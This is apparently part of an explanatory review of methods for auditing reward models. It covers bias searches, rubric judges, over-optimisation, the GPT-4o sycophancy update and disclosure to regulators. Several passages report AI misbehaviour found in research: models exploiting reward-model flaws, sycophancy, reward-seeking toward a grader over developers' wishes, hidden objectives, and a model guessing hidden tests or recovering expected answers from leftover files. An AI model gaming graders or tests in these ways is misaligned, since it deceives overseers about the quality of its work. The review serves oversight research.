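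Another topic was questions about plausible events that never happened. On these questions, the search found that adding a made-up quotation from a named official could raise the score. Wang and colleagues guessed that this was part of a broader pattern and wrote their own description, covering any specific invented details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, which means a 93% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The judge preferred the responses with these details only 16% of the time. This seems the most serious of the findings, and the search alone found only a narrow case of it.

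Several rounds of variation appeared to work better than one large batch. With 320 candidates in total per search, the search with the most rounds found the most biases and the strongest ones, while the single-round search found the fewest. This result is tentative because Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

### How many biases the search misses

Wang and colleagues estimated recall, the share of real biases that the search finds, by planting three biases in a reward model's scores: one for opening with a word like "Sure", one for using section headings, and one for using lists. For each feature, they made two versions of the scores. The first added a bonus for the feature, and the second, which stood in for the judge, subtracted it. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score, then checked whether the language model proposed the planted feature.

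It did best when a moderate share of the sampled answers had the feature. When almost none or almost all did, the language model had little to compare and recall fell. This is a problem for auditors because the most worrying biases may involve features that ordinary answers rarely contain.

The language model could also propose the right feature when noise nearly hid the bonus. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposals don't depend strictly on the scores. The proposals may partly be guesses based on which features often matter, and all three planted features are familiar ones. Recall could be far lower for an unusual feature such as triple spaces.

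Each condition had only ten trials, so even ten successes would be compatible with a true success rate of 72%. At that rate, a failed search would lower a 50% suspicion of a bias only to 22%.

The experiment also tested only the first step. A real bias must then survive several rounds of selection and the strict tests at the end. If the language model proposed 90% of biases and 60% of those survived, overall recall would be 54%. Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any "obvious and pervasive biases". That is reasonable for biases like the planted ones, but they could easily have missed subtle or local ones.

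### Training an explainer on the reward model's scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer higher than another. Each explanation names a feature, and two edits test the explanation. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that answer's score.

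In one example, the prompt asked for the solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, which is −1. Both answers were wrong: one worked through the steps and got 24, and the other just gave 4. The reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. The explainer identified the step-by-step explanation as a reason for the difference. Adding steps to the short answer raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

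The explainer first learns to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. It then generates many explanations of its own, and further training with DPO favours those that pass both tests. After this training, 38–48% of its explanations passed both, depending on the reward model and the explainer, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o and 19–23% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. More than half the explanations still fail at least one test, so an auditor should run the edits before trusting any explanation. The pass rate also doesn't measure how many biases the explainer never proposes.

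Using only 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six candidate biases, including padding, needlessly formal wording, repeating the user's own details, and precise statements of uncertainty such as "roughly 80–90% confidence". The last seems to conflict with the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues measured, but the reward models differ, and a precise range is unlike "I'm not entirely sure". A test that groups both kinds of statement as "uncertainty" could easily let the two effects cancel out.

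He and colleagues then added these biases to rejected answers and trained the reward model further on the results. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on finding the biases.

### Gaps in the topics and the judge

A reward model can have a bias on one kind of prompt that is hidden when results are averaged over many kinds. When Wang and colleagues tested seven types of formatting on a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

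Searching topic by topic can find a bias only if the search includes a topic where the bias appears. Suppose a bias appears in 5% of topics, and the auditor picks 20 topics at random. The chance that it appears in none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Bringing this below 5% would take 59 topics, even if the search always found the bias in topics where it appears. Wang and colleagues wrote their topics by hand, partly to provoke interesting answers, so their odds may be better or worse.

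The search can also miss a bias that the judge shares. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested language models that favoured flattery far more often than people did. With a judge like these, the search would discard flattery as a candidate however strongly the reward model rewarded it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not favour flattery in this way, but an auditor should check the judge against human choices for any bias that matters.

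Latents from a dictionary could point to candidate biases that a language model wouldn't propose, and researchers could then test them by rewriting answers. Wang and colleagues looked for undesirable latents that raise the score. Their first experiments were less fruitful than searching with a language model, but they think the approach deserves further study.

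## Limits of auditing a reward model in use

A language model may behave badly even if an auditor has tested its reward model for every bias anyone could think of and found nothing serious. The tests have to cover the reward that the developers actually use, the answers that the language model will produce during training, and every version of the reward used in that training. Even then, the language model may learn something other than what the reward model scores.

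### What laboratories disclose

Nearly all the audits described so far used open reward models, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The leading laboratories keep their reward models private. Tools such as reward-lens need the weights, and even tests based on rewritten answers need the model's scores, so outsiders can't use either on them. Open reward models are a poor substitute, because two reward models trained on identical data can differ if they were built on different base models.

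Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long, but its introduction covers all training after pretraining in one sentence. That sentence gives the aim, an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, but not the method. The card also mentions that crowd workers help with "preference selection", so training presumably still uses some human comparisons. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed.

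OpenAI disclosed more about its reward signals after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI combines many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

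An auditor who examined each signal separately could easily miss a problem like this. Suppose the primary signal takes 1 point off an answer for flattery and the user ratings add 2. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, flattery lowers the answer's overall score by 0.1 points. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the score by 0.2 points, although neither signal has changed.

### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

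Some rewards don't come from a reward model. In mathematics and programming, developers can compare an answer with the known solution or run unit tests on the code. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this depends on having a right answer to check against. Auditing such a check means reviewing ordinary code, which has no features to list but can still have flaws. For example, a program that has memorised three outputs will pass a test suite with only those three cases.

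For more open-ended tasks, developers can have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for telling the user to seek emergency care, 3 for mentioning heart attacks and 2 for asking about other symptoms. One simple way to turn the judge's verdicts into a reward is

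reward = (points for criteria met) / (total points)

An answer that meets the first two criteria gets 0.8. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the best version of the method improved results by up to 31% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a science one, compared with judges that gave a single overall rating. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several judges together as the reward. Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two did better than either alone.

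Outsiders don't know how much of the reward at a leading laboratory comes from each source. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes part of the model's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", a phrase that could refer to any of these methods.

With a judge, the auditor loses the single reward direction that makes an ordinary reward model easy to analyse. Part of it survives if the judge compares two answers and immediately outputs "A" or "B". A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation h by a vector for that token, so

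log-odds of A over B = (vector for A − vector for B) · h

The difference between the two vectors works like a reward direction, but it applies to a pair of answers in a particular order and under particular instructions. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, this formula describes only the last step, and the reasoning may already have determined the verdict by then. With a rubric, the judge gives one such verdict for each criterion. Developers can also change the reward by editing the rubric, without changing the model's weights.

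One advantage of rubrics is that anyone can read them. An auditor can see whether a rubric lists warmth as a criterion, but has to test the judge to find out whether it scores flattery as warmth.

### Training seeks out high scores

A random sample of answers is a poor guide to what training will produce. Suppose that a reward model has a flaw that affects 1 answer in 10,000, and that the affected answers always score highest. An auditor who reads 10,000 random answers has a 37% chance of seeing none of them:

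0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that the developers generate 1,000 answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The flaw appears in the chosen answer whenever at least one of the 1,000 has it:

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.095

About 9.5% of the outputs are now flawed, roughly 950 times the original rate. At the original rate, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 random answers to reduce the chance of missing the flaw to 5%.

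Reinforcement learning can do more damage. In an idealised form, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 1 and the flawed answers score 10 points more than all others, their total probability rises from 0.01% to about 69%.

Selection can also help the auditor, because scoring answers is much faster than reading them. If the auditor reads only the highest-scoring answer from each of 100 batches of 1,000, at least one will be flawed unless all 100,000 answers were sound. The chance that all were sound is about 1 in 22,000. This assumes that the auditor recognises the flaw and that the original model produces it often enough. Training can gradually lead a model to answers that it would originally have given once in a billion attempts, or never.

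Stronger selection eventually stops improving the answers. Their true quality rises at first and then levels off or falls, because the process increasingly exploits the reward model's errors. This is called over-optimisation. Researchers usually measure the pressure by KL divergence, K, which grows as the selected answers become less like the original model's. For the best of N answers, the conventional value is

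K = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the limit depends on the amount of preference data, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treated an open reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Their theory predicts that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

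√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. The experiments fit the predicted dependence on M well, although for the smallest models log M without the square root fit about equally well. Growth is slow either way. If the improvement were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Once K exceeds about log M, more pressure brings little real benefit and risks exploiting errors. These experiments involved neither human judges nor actual training of a language model, so the exact limits may differ in practice. An auditor should still report the pressure used in a test, since a clean result at K = 6 is weak evidence about a training run that reaches 20.

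Good accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't remove this problem. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared language model judges of creative writing. They trained a large judge on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes, used it as the reference, and trained smaller judges to imitate its choices. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the reference more often than judges that answered immediately. But when Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train language models, the immediate ones produced higher-rated models in seven of eight comparisons.

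In one run, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters trained a language model of the same size. The language model's Elo rating, which predicts how often it would win comparisons under the reference judge, peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end. On the usual Elo scale, the peak version would beat the final one about 85% of the time. Before its special training, the same judge agreed with the reference 60% of the time, compared with 83% afterwards, yet the language model trained with this earlier version of the judge ended slightly higher, at 542.

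The reasoning judges were also trained by a different method, so it is hard to say why they did worse. The reference is a model, not a group of readers, and a limited follow-up with another reference was inconclusive. But an auditor who compared these judges only on the fixed test set would usually have recommended the worse one for training.

### Rewards that change

An audit covers one version of a reward, and developers often change the reward. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training, and says it is always experimenting with new reward signals. Some changes are meant to prevent over-optimisation. As a language model improves, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from, so developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated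 retraining can slow over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Retraining still seems worthwhile, although each round makes the last audit less relevant.

Input tests are the easiest part of an audit to keep up to date, because developers can run them automatically on each new version. Feature dictionaries are harder because a new version may need a new dictionary and new labels. A reasonable compromise would be to repeat the input tests on every version and look inside the network only when a result changes. The threshold for a change has to be fairly strict, because testing 20 biases on 10 versions means 200 tests, and at the usual 5% level about ten would raise an alarm by chance.

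The audit can become outdated even if the reward model stays the same. If training has made the language model's answers longer and more technical than the ones the auditor tested, the old tests no longer cover what the reward model is scoring. The auditor needs to test new answers from the language model during training.

### What the trained model learns

Rewards can also affect a model's behavior outside the situations in which developers use them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' new habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors partly to a reward signal for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style in ChatGPT. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as other responses.

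OpenAI used this signal only for the Nerdy personality, but goblin mentions rose during training by almost the same proportion in answers without that personality. One likely reason is that OpenAI reused answers generated in training as examples for models to imitate. An auditor who checked only the rewards for ordinary conversations would have missed the cause.

A more serious possibility is that the model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They then trained the copies on invented documents, much as Marks and colleagues did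 when they planted a hidden objective. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers a certain style of code and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure was

grader gap = (use of the style when the grader prefers it) − (use of the style when the leadership prefers it)

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In a separate test, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty.

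This means a perfectly good reward model could train a model that behaves well only because it expects a reward. A model that dislikes flattery and a model that expects the grader to penalise flattery would get the same scores, so no audit of the reward model could tell them apart. The experiment doesn't show how common this is in released models, which also go through safety training.

Anthropic looked for something similar in Claude Mythos 5 using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. The descriptions mentioned graders more often as training went on, especially in tasks whose graders the model could exploit, but rarely mentioned them in transcripts of ordinary use within the company. When the researchers suppressed the model's awareness of graders, it changed how it presented its work, but they saw no significant effect on more serious traits. This is fairly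 reassuring, although the descriptions can leave out things the model represents.

### Claims for regulators

Developers increasingly have to convince regulators as well as themselves. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that AI laws have begun to require evidence that behavioural tests can't provide. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Their survey is weaker than their general argument because they checked only four of these against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest.

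They accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model has some capability or that its bias stays within certain bounds, but not as evidence that it has no hidden objective or never deceives. A model that hides its objective during testing leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. If both are certain to pass, an auditor who put the chance of a hidden objective at 50% before the test should still put it at 50% afterwards.

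Seth and Sankarapu think internal methods are necessary here but not yet good enough, and propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would support a claim about its model with a linear probe, a patching experiment, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would repeat all three on secure hardware within a fixed budget, and publish the outcome even if the developer's results did not replicate. Seth and Sankarapu think much of this is feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest ones.

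The pilot seems worth trying, but it would leave most of the gap open. It covers only claims that an evaluator can decide on a test set, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons". An evaluator would need examples of a hidden objective to test for it this way, and the difficulty is that nobody has them. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between three methods will make up for the weaknesses of each. But if all three use the same narrow examples, they could all miss the same thing.

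Some of their supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite the 2025 auditing game as a success for interpretability, but one of the three winning teams had no SAEs. The game is therefore better evidence for the value of access to data and weights than for the value of internal analysis. They also cite probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. If 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99% of such a probe's alarms would be false.

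A laboratory has much better access when it audits its own models. Anthropic used language models to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos 5. It found cases in which the model guessed what a hidden test would check, or recovered the expected answer from leftover files, but no sign of unexpected coherent goals. Outsiders cannot repeat this review, so Seth and Sankarapu would call any safety claim based on it "fragile", though such a claim could still be true.

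An audit of the reward could support a narrower claim, for example that adding flattery raised the average score by less than 0.1 points for stated kinds of prompt and at a stated selection pressure. An outside evaluator could check that claim using only the scores. The check would not rule out a hidden objective, but it would help regulators see what the training encouraged.

### The case for auditing anyway

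A bad result is much stronger evidence than a clean one. If a reward model favours flattery on ordinary answers, training will probably exploit that preference, but developers can correct the reward model before training begins. The problem is harder to trace in a finished model, because many signals and datasets have shaped its behaviour by then.

The goblin investigation shows that a useful audit can be simple. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy signal tended to score the answers with these words higher. The audit required only access to the scores and answers, not a feature dictionary or probes. OpenAI then removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees noticed the same habit in the new model, the company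 had to add an instruction against it to Codex's prompt.

An auditor might not have thought of goblins in advance, although an automated search comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers could have suggested them. The GPT-4o update is a clearer missed opportunity, because people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. Results on the company's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. Adding flattery to a few hundred answers and checking the *combined* reward would have taken little work, and might well have revealed the problem before training.
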